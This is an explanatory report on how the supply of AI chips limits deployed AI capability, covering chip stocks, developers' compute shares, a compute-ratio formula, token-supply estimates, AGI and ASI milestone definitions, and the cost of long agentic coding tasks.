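# Physical compute as a limit on deployed AI capability and on AGI and ASI timelines

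## Compute, deployed capability and the ratio between supply and need

Compute is the computing power that AI systems run on. It comes from specialised chips, together with the memory, networks, buildings and electricity that the chips need. Developers use compute to build a model and again each time the model handles a request. Chips are slow and expensive to make, so a developer can have a working model and still lack the hardware to offer it to everyone who wants it.

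That gap matters for forecasts of AGI (AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and ASI (AI much better than the best humans at nearly all of them). These forecasts usually give a date for the first such system, but how much work AI does after that date also depends on how many instances the chips can run.

### What an AI chip does

A language model is a neural network, in effect a long list of numbers (the weights) that turn an input into an output. It reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. To write each token, a chip multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by the weights and adds up the results, layer after layer.

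AI chips are processors that do many of these multiplications at once. Nvidia's H100 is rated at 1,979 teraFLOP per second, or about two quadrillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by dividing their ratings by the H100's. Its *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each is rated about 2.3 times as fast.

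Training uses the same arithmetic with a correction step added. The chips run the model on example text, compare its output with the right answer, and adjust the model's weights to shrink the error. A large training run repeats this on tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, skips the correction but uses compute for every request. In Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, the compute researcher Lennart Heim explains that bigger models need more compute to serve as well as to train, and that demand for compute grows with both the number of users and how much each of them asks for. If ten times as many people each use AI ten times as heavily, they need close to 100 times as much compute.

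### How developers divide their chips

A developer uses its chips for three kinds of work. Final training runs produce the models the developer releases, experiments test ideas for better models, and inference runs existing models.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, 9.6% of it on the final training runs of released models. The estimated shares for MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest of the three companies' R&D compute spending went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computation than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

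The split between R&D and inference varies much more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025 and gave R&D the larger share in 2024. Anthropic published its costs in October 2026 in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from these figures that serving paying customers took at most 27% of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, down from at most 44% a year earlier. Including free access raises the share spent on serving users to about a third.

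In the Anthropic figure, the remaining two thirds of compute covers training and research, but also Claude's work for Anthropic's own staff. That work is inference, although the accounts class it as R&D. The share of compute that runs models is therefore larger than the share that serves customers. Which share a forecaster should use depends on whose access to the models they are forecasting.

Developers can move most of their chips from one use to another. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Some models run on cloud companies' own products, though, and Epoch AI points out that developers may be unable to redirect that capacity to research. The chips that developers can reallocate are unavailable for experiments while they serve customers. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, Brockman said that the company's most intense internal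 conversations are about this allocation.

### Existing capability and deployed capability

Compute bears on three separate questions about any AI capability. The first is when a system with that capability will first exist, which depends largely on training and experiment compute and on algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute. The second is how widely people can run the system, which depends on inference compute. The third is how fast AI will speed up the research that produces its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, which depends on experiment compute and on the inference compute that runs the AI researchers.

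Deployed capability is what AI is available to do for a stated group of users at a stated scale. It can be far below the capability of the best existing models. In August 2025, days after OpenAI released GPT-5, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters "We have better models, and we just can't offer them", and blamed a lack of capacity, as Fortune (2025) reported. A forecaster who judged the state of AI that month by what ChatGPT's users could do would have dated those better models too late, while one who judged it by OpenAI's best internal model would have overestimated what the public had.

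Such a gap does not prove a chip shortage, though. Anthropic at first withheld its Mythos-class models from the public because they were so good at finding security weaknesses in software. It made the first one generally available in June 2026 (Nolan, 2026). If that was the reason for the delay, more chips would not have brought the release forward.

### The compute ratio

To find out whether chips could be the limit in a given case, a forecaster can compare the compute on hand with the compute that the wanted use would take. The natural unit is the copy: one running instance of a model, working on its own task. The compute ratio is then

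R = (C × s × u) / (n × c)

The top line counts the chips at work on inference at a typical moment. The bottom line counts the chips that the wanted copies would occupy. A toy case with round numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Toy value |
|---|---|---|
| C | chips the developer can use | 1,000,000 |
| s | share of them used for inference | 40% |
| u | fraction of the time those chips are busy | 50% |
| c | chips that one copy occupies | 4 |
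| n | copies wanted at the same time | 500,000 |

Of the million chips, 400,000 are for inference, and on average 200,000 of those are busy. Each copy uses four chips, so the busy chips run 50,000 copies. Meeting the demand for 500,000 copies would take 2,000,000 busy chips, so R = 200,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.1. The fleet size is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The other values only keep the arithmetic easy.

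The symbols n and R are easy to misread. The number n is how many copies are working at the same moment, not the number of users. Five million people who each keep a copy busy a tenth of the time need 500,000 copies on average, and more at the busiest hour. Heim notes that inference demand spikes while people are awake, so an R calculated from daily averages can exceed 1 while users still run into limits at midday.

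The other is u, which should account only for the hours when a chip does nothing. A busy chip never reaches its rated speed; Denain and Wu, for example, assume 15 to 35% of the peak rate in pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. That loss belongs in c, the number of real chips a copy takes at the speed they actually reach. Counting it in both c and u makes R several times too low.

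If R is 1 or more, the chips can run every copy anyone wants at that scale, and any limit on deployment comes from something else, such as price, safety policy, or the model's errors. If R is far above 1 when a capability first appears, because chips accumulated beforehand, forecasters call the surplus a compute overhang. If R is below 1, it is the share of wanted copies that can run at once, which is one in ten in the toy case.

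A shortage of that size still leaves 50,000 copies running, but the developer has to choose who gets them. It can give each user a tenth of the time they want, serve a tenth of the users in full, or send most requests to a smaller model that needs fewer chips. AI companies have used all of these methods in some form. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude reached five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, and Anthropic told subscribers that sessions would use up their allowance faster at peak times. By default, ChatGPT automatically sends each question to either a slow reasoning model or a quick one. Heim thinks companies could also raise prices until demand fell, but that for now they prefer to ration so that everybody gets some access.

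The number of copies people want depends on the price, so n has to be stated for a given price or for a fixed job, such as "enough copies to do all the coding at this company". Anthropic's prospectus describes a "compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". In the terms used here, R was below 1 at Anthropic's prices, though it might not have been at double those prices.

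Scale changes R just as much. If the developer in the toy example has 5,000 researchers and each wants one copy running all day, the same 50,000 copies give R = 10. The same model on the same chips is therefore abundant inside the company but scarce outside it, so R means little unless the scale is reported with it.

A developer can raise R only so far by reallocating the chips it already has. If the toy developer stopped all training and experiments and never let a chip idle, s and u would both be 100%. It could then run 250,000 copies, but R would still be only 0.5. Raising R further would take more chips or fewer chips per copy, and both change over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year while compute capacity had grown 2.6 times, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work. If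 the toy developer's supply and efficiency grew at those rates and demand for copies stayed constant, R would go from 0.1 to 0.46 in twelve months, though demand would probably grow too. R and the capability it refers to both need a date, because a better model may take more chips per copy than the one it replaces.

### The milestones that forecasters use

Forecasts of AGI differ partly because forecasters mean different things by the term. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has mostly replaced it with narrower milestones, which other forecasters now use too. Some of the definitions implicitly include a compute ratio.

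AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines **Automated Coder (AC)** as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group's earlier and more exact definition, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), requires AIs that, working alone and using no more than 5% of the company's compute, are as productive as its human coders would be without AI. An AI that needed half the company's compute to do all the coding would not qualify.

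AC replaced an even stricter milestone, the "superhuman coder". AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defined this as an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer, with the company able to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, again on 5% of its compute. If the toy developer has 1,000 research engineers, it needs to run 30,000 agents on 50,000 chips. At four chips per copy, those chips can run only 12,500 agents, even if they are never idle, so R is about 0.42. The developer could therefore have an AI with the required skill and still not reach the milestone.

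**Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** In the 2025 model, a SAR is an AI that can fully automate AI research and development. The hard part beyond coding is research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. A SAR's taste has to match that of a team in which every member is as good as the top human researcher. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a rougher test, which is that the company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The choice presumably depends on how many AI researchers the company's chips can run, which the rougher test doesn't specify.

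A **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of cognitive work. This requires more breadth than SAR, since an AI could run a whole research programme and still be worse than a radiologist at reading scans. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) makes clear that "AGI" in the group's own charts means TED-AI. It also resolves a long-standing ambiguity in the group's dates, which now assume that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it.

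In the 2025 model, an AI counts as ASI when it outperforms the best humans by twice as much as the best humans outperform the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The 2025 model's working version of TED-AI is the most useful of these for thinking about compute. If placed in the present with a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, the AI must be able to fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It has to be able to do any 10% of those jobs at once using half of the country's AI-relevant compute, but not all of them, because the forecasters think there may not be enough compute to run that many copies. For an AI that just passes, all of the country's AI-relevant compute would cover 20% of the jobs, or somewhat more if some jobs need fewer chips than others. For the whole set of jobs, R can therefore be as low as about 0.2 on the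 day the milestone arrives, even if all of that compute is diverted from other uses.

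## How to count the compute that is available

Calculating the compute ratio starts with C, the number of chips a developer can use. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its data-centre capacity year by year, so forecasters have to estimate C for the others. The safest way is to start with the world's stock of AI chips and subtract those that other companies use, those not yet switched on and those used for training. Converting the remaining chips into a supply of tokens requires a model of how the chips' time is used.

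### The world's stock

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is an open database of the AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or shipped. Chip companies rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue, prices and analysts' estimates, and most of its 90% intervals span a factor of about two. It is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon.

The world's stock of AI compute had reached about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That figure was soon out of date. About 12 million had been sold by mid-2025, and 2.6-fold growth over the following year puts the stock near 31 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a tenth of the world's stock at the end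 of 2025.

Sold chips add to the available compute only once they are installed. Chip companies record a sale on delivery, but the buyer may be a firm that assembles servers, which must then be installed in a data centre with enough power. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it had cut this to weeks. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after the sale, or 12 million if they start after two quarters. The lag also varies by product. Overheating racks delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months in early 2025.

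Another way to count chips is to start from a data centre's electricity use. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling need power too. Dividing a site's total power by the rating of one chip therefore gives about twice the real number of chips.

### Owners and users

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the stock, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

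Ownership is a poor guide to use, since most of these companies rent chips out. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on. Google is harder to assess because it both rents out chips and develops AI. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and had 69% of them running, or 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind, its AI lab, used 35% of the cloud half, mainly to run Gemini models for business customers, and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of 3.4 million, or about 1.6 million. By these figures, DeepMind used roughly a third of the chips that an ownership table lists under Google.

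In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of this kind for five developers, covering research, training and inference together. The last column compares each estimate with the 16 million H100-equivalents that would have been running if the installation lag was one quarter.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
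| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the running stock with a one-quarter lag and 51% with a two-quarter lag. This fits Epoch AI's judgement in May that the five together probably had less than half. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, companies that run open-weight models (which anyone can download), and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

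The estimates differ in quality. The estimate for OpenAI rests on the company's own disclosure of 1.9 gigawatts, and a separate calculation from its reported cloud bill gives almost the same result, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic depends largely on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. The totals also differ in what they cover. Anthropic's includes the chips that cloud companies use to serve Claude to their own customers, about a tenth of the total. OpenAI's leaves out Microsoft's equivalent, which might add as much as 25%.

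Shares also shift as companies rent from each other. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, so a 2026 count that assigns SpaceXAI everything SpaceX owns and Anthropic everything it rents counts Colossus 1 twice. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. If the two largest developers started with 20% of the world's stock between them, and their computing power quadrupled each year while the world's stock tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

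### How much of a developer's share is at work

OpenAI's even split between R&D and inference leaves about 870,000 of its H100-equivalents to serve users. Epoch AI bases that split on reported spending, so the division of chips may not be exactly even. The estimate of DeepMind's R&D compute is little more than a guess. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports a cost line that consists mostly of shared AI research, and its size weakly suggests that DeepMind used something like a million H100-equivalents for R&D.

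Nobody outside the companies knows how busy the chips are. Epoch AI counts the capacity a developer has available and does not estimate how much of it sits idle, so the utilization fraction u in the compute ratio has to be an explicit assumption. If u is 50%, as in the toy case, OpenAI would have had about 435,000 H100-equivalents answering users at a typical moment, roughly 2% of the 20 million that chip companies had sold.

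### Why chips are not yet tokens

H100-equivalents measure arithmetic, which is only part of what a language model needs. A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it reads the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reread the prompt for every token of the answer. In the second, called decoding, it writes the answer one token at a time.

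During prefill, the chips process thousands of tokens in parallel, so their computing speed is the limit. Decoding takes little arithmetic per token, but for each token the chips must fetch the model's weights from memory, along with the stored results for everything the model has read and written so far. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between a chip's memory and its processors, therefore limits decoding speed. Serving many users at once increases total output, because one fetch of the weights yields a token for each user.

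Long prompts require more work in both stages. The model compares each token with every earlier one, so the arithmetic needed to read a prompt grows faster than the prompt's length. The stored results for an 8,000-token prompt take up about 280 megabytes in Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. For a 128,000-token prompt, they take up about 4.5 gigabytes, and the chips have to fetch all of it again for every token they write.

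For work like this, ratings based on arithmetic can be badly off. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced an index for Epoch AI that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that, on this index, an Nvidia GB300 chip has about 25 times the capacity of an H100 for running AI agents, though its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, made up about 73% of the world's capacity for agents in mid-2026 but only half of its rated computing power, according to a Russian-language news report on Epoch AI's data, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). But when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half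 of what the index predicted.

The number of tokens a single machine can generate per second depends on how fast each user's answer has to arrive. In results that the benchmarking body MLCommons published in November 2026, a rack of Nvidia's newest chips generated 48,929 tokens a second while serving 1,536 requests at once, or about 32 for each user. With five requests, the same type of rack generated 804 tokens a second, or 161 for each user, so a supply figure for one of these speeds is a poor guide to supply at the other.

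### Epoch AI's estimate of the token supply

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, is the most explicit public attempt to estimate token output from the number of chips. They asked how many tokens a second the world could produce if every Blackwell chip sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6. Those chips, 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s, made up about 40% of the world's rated computing power. Emberson and Sevilla assumed the chips were in racks of 72. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights and was the most capable open model on Epoch AI's own capabilities index at the time. They required at least 35 tokens a second for each user and tried three kinds of request, each with a 1,000-token answer. The prompts were 8,000 tokens for general use and 25,000 or 128,000 for AI agents.

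With the shortest prompts, a GB200 rack serving B users at once needs

arithmetic time ≈ 1.5 × B milliseconds

memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds

to read all their prompts and write all their answers. The 869 is almost entirely the cost of fetching the weights, 500 gigabytes of them, once for each of the 1,000 tokens in an answer. The rack can do both kinds of work at the same time, because servers start reading the next prompts while memory traffic holds up the current answers. The job therefore takes as long as the slower of the two.

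With 100 users, memory access takes 919 milliseconds and arithmetic takes 150, so the rack writes 100,000 tokens in 0.92 seconds, or about 109,000 a second. At 869 users both take 1.3 seconds and the rack writes about 667,000 tokens a second. Adding more users beyond that slows everyone's answers without increasing the rack's total speed. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the two times are equal at 130 users.

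Emberson and Sevilla's full model also includes some arithmetic that can't overlap in this way, and speculative decoding, in which a small language model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass. The full model gives a little over 600,000 tokens a second per rack.

Real servers fall short of that. To find out by how much, they fitted the model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to share K2.6's design, from InferenceX, a public collection of benchmark runs kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best fit had chips reaching 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. This cut the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. Multiplied across all the racks, the fitted model gives:

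| Prompt and answer length (tokens) | Output tokens per second, all Blackwell chips |
|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million |

Output falls by a factor of 40 from the top row to the bottom. Most of the drop comes from the prompts, which are 16 times as long in the bottom row. The remaining factor of 2.5 arises because each token takes more compute to process when the context is long.

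The fit is weaker than 111 runs might suggest. Before the correction, the theoretical model overestimated the test results by a factor of five on average, though by less at high throughput. The largest runs also used far fewer chips than a full rack, so the figure for a rack is an extrapolation. It does look plausible next to an outside result, the 486,141 tokens a second that a GB200 rack reached on DeepSeek-R1, another large open model, in the benchmark table on NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*. Throughput in the same table varies greatly with the choice of model. A GB300 rack reached about 1.05 million tokens a second on the much smaller gpt-oss-120B, and 19,512 on Llama 3.1 405B with long documents as input.

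Emberson and Sevilla also treated every request as a single turn, with a prompt the model reads from scratch. Agents keep going back to the same context, and a server that keeps the KV cache can skip most of the rereading. WEKA, which sells storage, and the cloud company Nebius replayed real coding sessions on eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Nexithon Technologies reports that 60% of the reading work repeated context already processed, and that extra storage for the cache raised output per chip-hour 3.7 times. Servers with good caching could probably exceed the 500 million by a wide margin.

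Supply grows as companies install more and better chips. Emberson and Sevilla found that total computing speed is growing 3.4-fold a year and total memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. The slower of the two limits token supply in the long run, so they project that supply for a fixed model will grow 3.4-fold a year.

### Setting demand beside supply

No one measures how many tokens people want, so Emberson and Sevilla used stand-ins for demand. Google reported processing 1.2 billion tokens a second across its products, a figure that very likely includes input tokens. With eight input tokens for each output token, about 130 million of those would be output. The research group Exponential View estimated about 5 billion tokens a second for all providers.

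The main demand range assumes heavier use by software engineers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about a million output tokens per person per day if prompts are 25 times as long as answers. Some of Apple's engineers may reportedly spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens at Kimi K2.6's prices. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. If they all used tokens at Meta's or Apple's rate, they would use between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

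With 25,000-token prompts, the supply of 6 billion is 1.5 to 30 times demand. With 128,000-token prompts, it is 0.125 to 2.5 times demand, and Emberson and Sevilla conclude that the chips would have difficulty meeting demand.

That last comparison is inconsistent because the demand range assumes 25 input tokens for each output token, while the supply figure assumes 128. If Meta's 60 trillion tokens were also split 128 to 1, they would include only about 180,000 output tokens per person per day, and the bottom of the demand range would fall from 200 million to about 30 million a second. Chips would have trouble meeting demand only if engineers wanted the same amount of output with five times as much input. That could happen as agents take on larger codebases, but it is a further assumption.

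Their check on Exponential View's figure of 5 billion tokens a second also confuses input with output. They say the chips could serve all of these tokens, at least with short and medium prompts, but this compares total tokens with a capacity measured in output tokens. With 128 input tokens for each output token, only about 39 million of the 5 billion are output, well within the 500 million available. It is safest to assume that a company's announced token count includes input, and to divide it to estimate the output.

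Rapid growth in demand is a better reason to expect a shortage. Google's token count and Exponential View's estimate have both been growing about tenfold a year, while supply has grown 3.4-fold, so the ratio of demand to supply rises about 2.9-fold each year. At that rate, and at the medium prompt length, a 1.5-fold surplus at the end of 2025 would be gone in under five months and a 30-fold surplus in a little over three years. Epoch AI later found that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If supply kept growing that fast, demand would still overtake it, but later.

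Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge that the tenfold trend leaves much uncertain. They don't know how large the models behind those tokens are, so part of the growth may come from small models that need few chips. Prices also changed over the period. They leave out improvements in inference efficiency, which could raise or lower demand for large models, because better models attract more work but small models also become good enough to replace large ones. They use Kimi K2.6 as a stand-in for the leading closed models, whose designs are secret.

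### From the world's supply to one company's

The 6 billion tokens a second is an upper limit for all Blackwell chips combined. It assumes that every chip is installed and that none is training or idle. It is too high for any single developer, but it can be scaled down to estimate what one developer can serve.

The 3.4 million Blackwell chips are equivalent to about 8.5 million H100s, so at the medium prompt length each H100-equivalent produces about 700 output tokens a second. OpenAI's 870,000 H100-equivalents for inference could therefore produce about 610 million tokens a second, or about 300 million if they are busy half the time. OpenAI's figure covers only capacity already in use, so it needs no further discount for uninstalled chips.

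This estimate still assumes that OpenAI serves a model the size of Kimi K2.6. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sold for 7.5 times as much per output token as K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI kept about half of that price as gross profit and that Moonshot charged little more than its costs. If so, a GPT-5.5 token cost 3.75 times as much to produce. If cost is proportional to chip time, OpenAI's supply drops to about 80 million output tokens a second, a seventy-fifth of the headline figure. The true number was probably lower still, because many of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 were older Hopper chips, which produce fewer tokens for the same rated speed.

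## How to estimate the compute a capability needs

The bottom line of the compute ratio multiplies the number of copies people want by the chips that each copy occupies. The chips per copy depend on the work, and a forecaster can build an estimate from three quantities:

compute per success = tokens per attempt × compute per token × attempts per success

Using price per token instead of compute per token gives the estimate in dollars. Developers publish their prices but keep their chip counts secret, so nearly all the evidence is in dollars, and the forecaster has to convert it to compute at the end.

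### Tokens per attempt

Long tasks usually go to agents, which are models that work in a loop. At each step, the model reads its instructions and the whole history of the task, writes a command and gets the result back, so it reads far more than it writes. Servers keep the KV cache between steps, and developers charge much less for text that the model can take from the cache, but rereading can still make up most of the bill. The *Claude Code EAP Report* attributes 93–97% of the cost of a coding task in one user's logs to cache operations and under 7% to output.

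The number of tokens depends on the model and its settings as well as on the task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 per task on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 at its High effort setting and $44.70 at Max. It scored lower at Max than at Xhigh, the cheaper setting just below. Opus 5.5's tokens cost half as much, but it needed $12.82 per task to match Fable's score at High.

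Price per token is therefore of little use by itself. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks. The cost per task stayed about the same, according to *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing firm.

### Compute per token

To process one token, the chips do roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight the model uses. Many large models use only a small part of their weights on any one token. In Emberson and Sevilla's model, a GB200 rack needs 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic for a Kimi K2.6 request of 9,000 tokens. The rack's rated speed is about that of 180 H100s, so the request takes about 60 billion operations per token. That implies Kimi K2.6 uses about 30 billion of its trillion weights on each token.

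At that rate an H100 could process about 33,000 tokens a second, but most of them would be input. With 25 input tokens for each output token, one output token takes about 1.6 trillion operations, including the input. An H100 running at 65% of its rated speed would then generate about 820 output tokens a second, not far from the fitted model's 700.

Caching removes most of this arithmetic but none of the memory traffic, so memory traffic is the larger load on the hardware for agents with long contexts and good caches.

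### Attempts per success

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and somebody can tell a success from a failure, a success takes 1/p attempts on average. The technology site VentureBeat ran a small test that shows how much this matters. It planted five kinds of bug in a program of 8,400 lines and gave each of four models three tries at each. The Romanian site Playtech's *Un test de programare arată cât de mult plătesc companiile pentru AI* gives the results:

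| Model | Passes in 15 attempts | Total cost | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | $89 | $8.90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | $29 | $3.22 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 5 | $10 | $2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4 | $1 | $0.25 |

Costs per success are comparable only between models that completed the same tasks. DeepSeek's model cost 1/36 as much per success as Fable, but three of its four passes were on the easiest bug, which every model fixed every time. No model fixed the hardest bug, in which two errors hid each other. For that bug p was zero, and if it stayed at zero, no number of further attempts would have been enough. Fifteen attempts are also too few to show that a model with ten passes is better than one with nine.

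### A long task, step by step

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* is a benchmark of long programming tasks, built with METR, which measures what AI agents can do. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, but it can run the original and read its documentation. Hidden tests then check that the two programs give identical output. One of the programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251.

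To price such a run today, suppose the agent calls the model 2,500 times, with 150,000 tokens of context on average. Each call adds 1,600 new tokens, 600 of which the model writes itself. That makes one call every 20 seconds over 14 hours. These counts are assumptions, chosen to fit the bill: at the prices of Opus 4.8, the next model, they come to about $250 if a cache read costs a tenth of the normal input price. At November 2026 prices:

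| Tokens | Number | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context read from the cache | 375 million | $75 | $75 |
| New text written to the cache | 4 million | $20 | $40 |
| Output | 1.5 million | $30 | $60 |
| Total per attempt | | $125 | $175 |

Without the cache, the input alone would cost $1,500 on Opus 5.5.

The next step is to adjust for the success rate. Opus 4.7 solved 56% of MirrorCode, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If Opus 5.5 did no better, a success would cost $125 / 0.56, or about $223. This estimate applies an average over many programs to a single one, and it depends on what counts as success. The best rebuilds of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI calls them near-perfect, but they fail the benchmark because Epoch AI requires a rebuild to pass 100% of tests.

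At $150 an hour, the wage METR assumes for a junior AI researcher, 2 to 17 weeks of human work cost $12,000 to $102,000. The AI costs 0.2% to 2% of that. It would still cost less than the lowest human estimate if only one attempt in 90 worked, as long as the tests could identify the successful attempt.

Ordinary work seldom comes with such tests. If an engineer spent two days reviewing the 16,000 lines, that would add $2,400, more than ten times what the AI cost. Published costs per task usually leave out this review. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, for example, counts only what the developer charges for tokens. The models probably also saw the original programs in training, but memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the result. Epoch AI found that the models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they did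 show signs of having memorised.

The last step is to convert the price into chip time. If half of the $125 is gross profit and an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the run uses about 31 H100-hours. An estimate based on the hardware is much lower. For a model built like Kimi K2.6, an H100 running at its rated speed needs about two minutes of arithmetic to process 4 million new tokens. Fetching the stored context, about 5 gigabytes for each of 1.5 million output tokens, takes a little over two hours at 30% of the chip's memory bandwidth. The hardware estimate leaves out the extra arithmetic for long contexts, the time spent fetching weights, idle time and the fact that Opus is probably larger. The price-based estimate depends on a guessed profit margin and rent. Spread over the 14 hours, the two estimates imply that one copy occupies between 0.16 and 2.2 H100s.

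### A fixed capability gets cheaper while the newest can get dearer

Any estimate of the compute a capability needs goes out of date within months. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compiled the cost of running models on standard benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the price of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because those models were larger and reasoned at greater length.

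Only part of the fall in price comes from needing less compute. To isolate that part, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, whose prices competition keeps close to cost, and divided out the decline in hardware prices. That left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithmic progress. A forecaster who counts supply in H100-equivalents should use the threefold figure, because that count already includes better hardware. Using the full 5- to 10-fold fall would count hardware improvements twice.

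Other estimates vary widely. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the price of reaching the highest scores on a science test fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell 1.7-fold. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a much higher rate, though a commenter objected that benchmark scores overstate the speed of algorithmic progress. The evidence is most limited for software work, where Gundlach and colleagues had 21 prices from 19 models. Using a measure that doesn't depend on prices, Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that models that run on a single consumer graphics card reach the frontier's performance within about a year.

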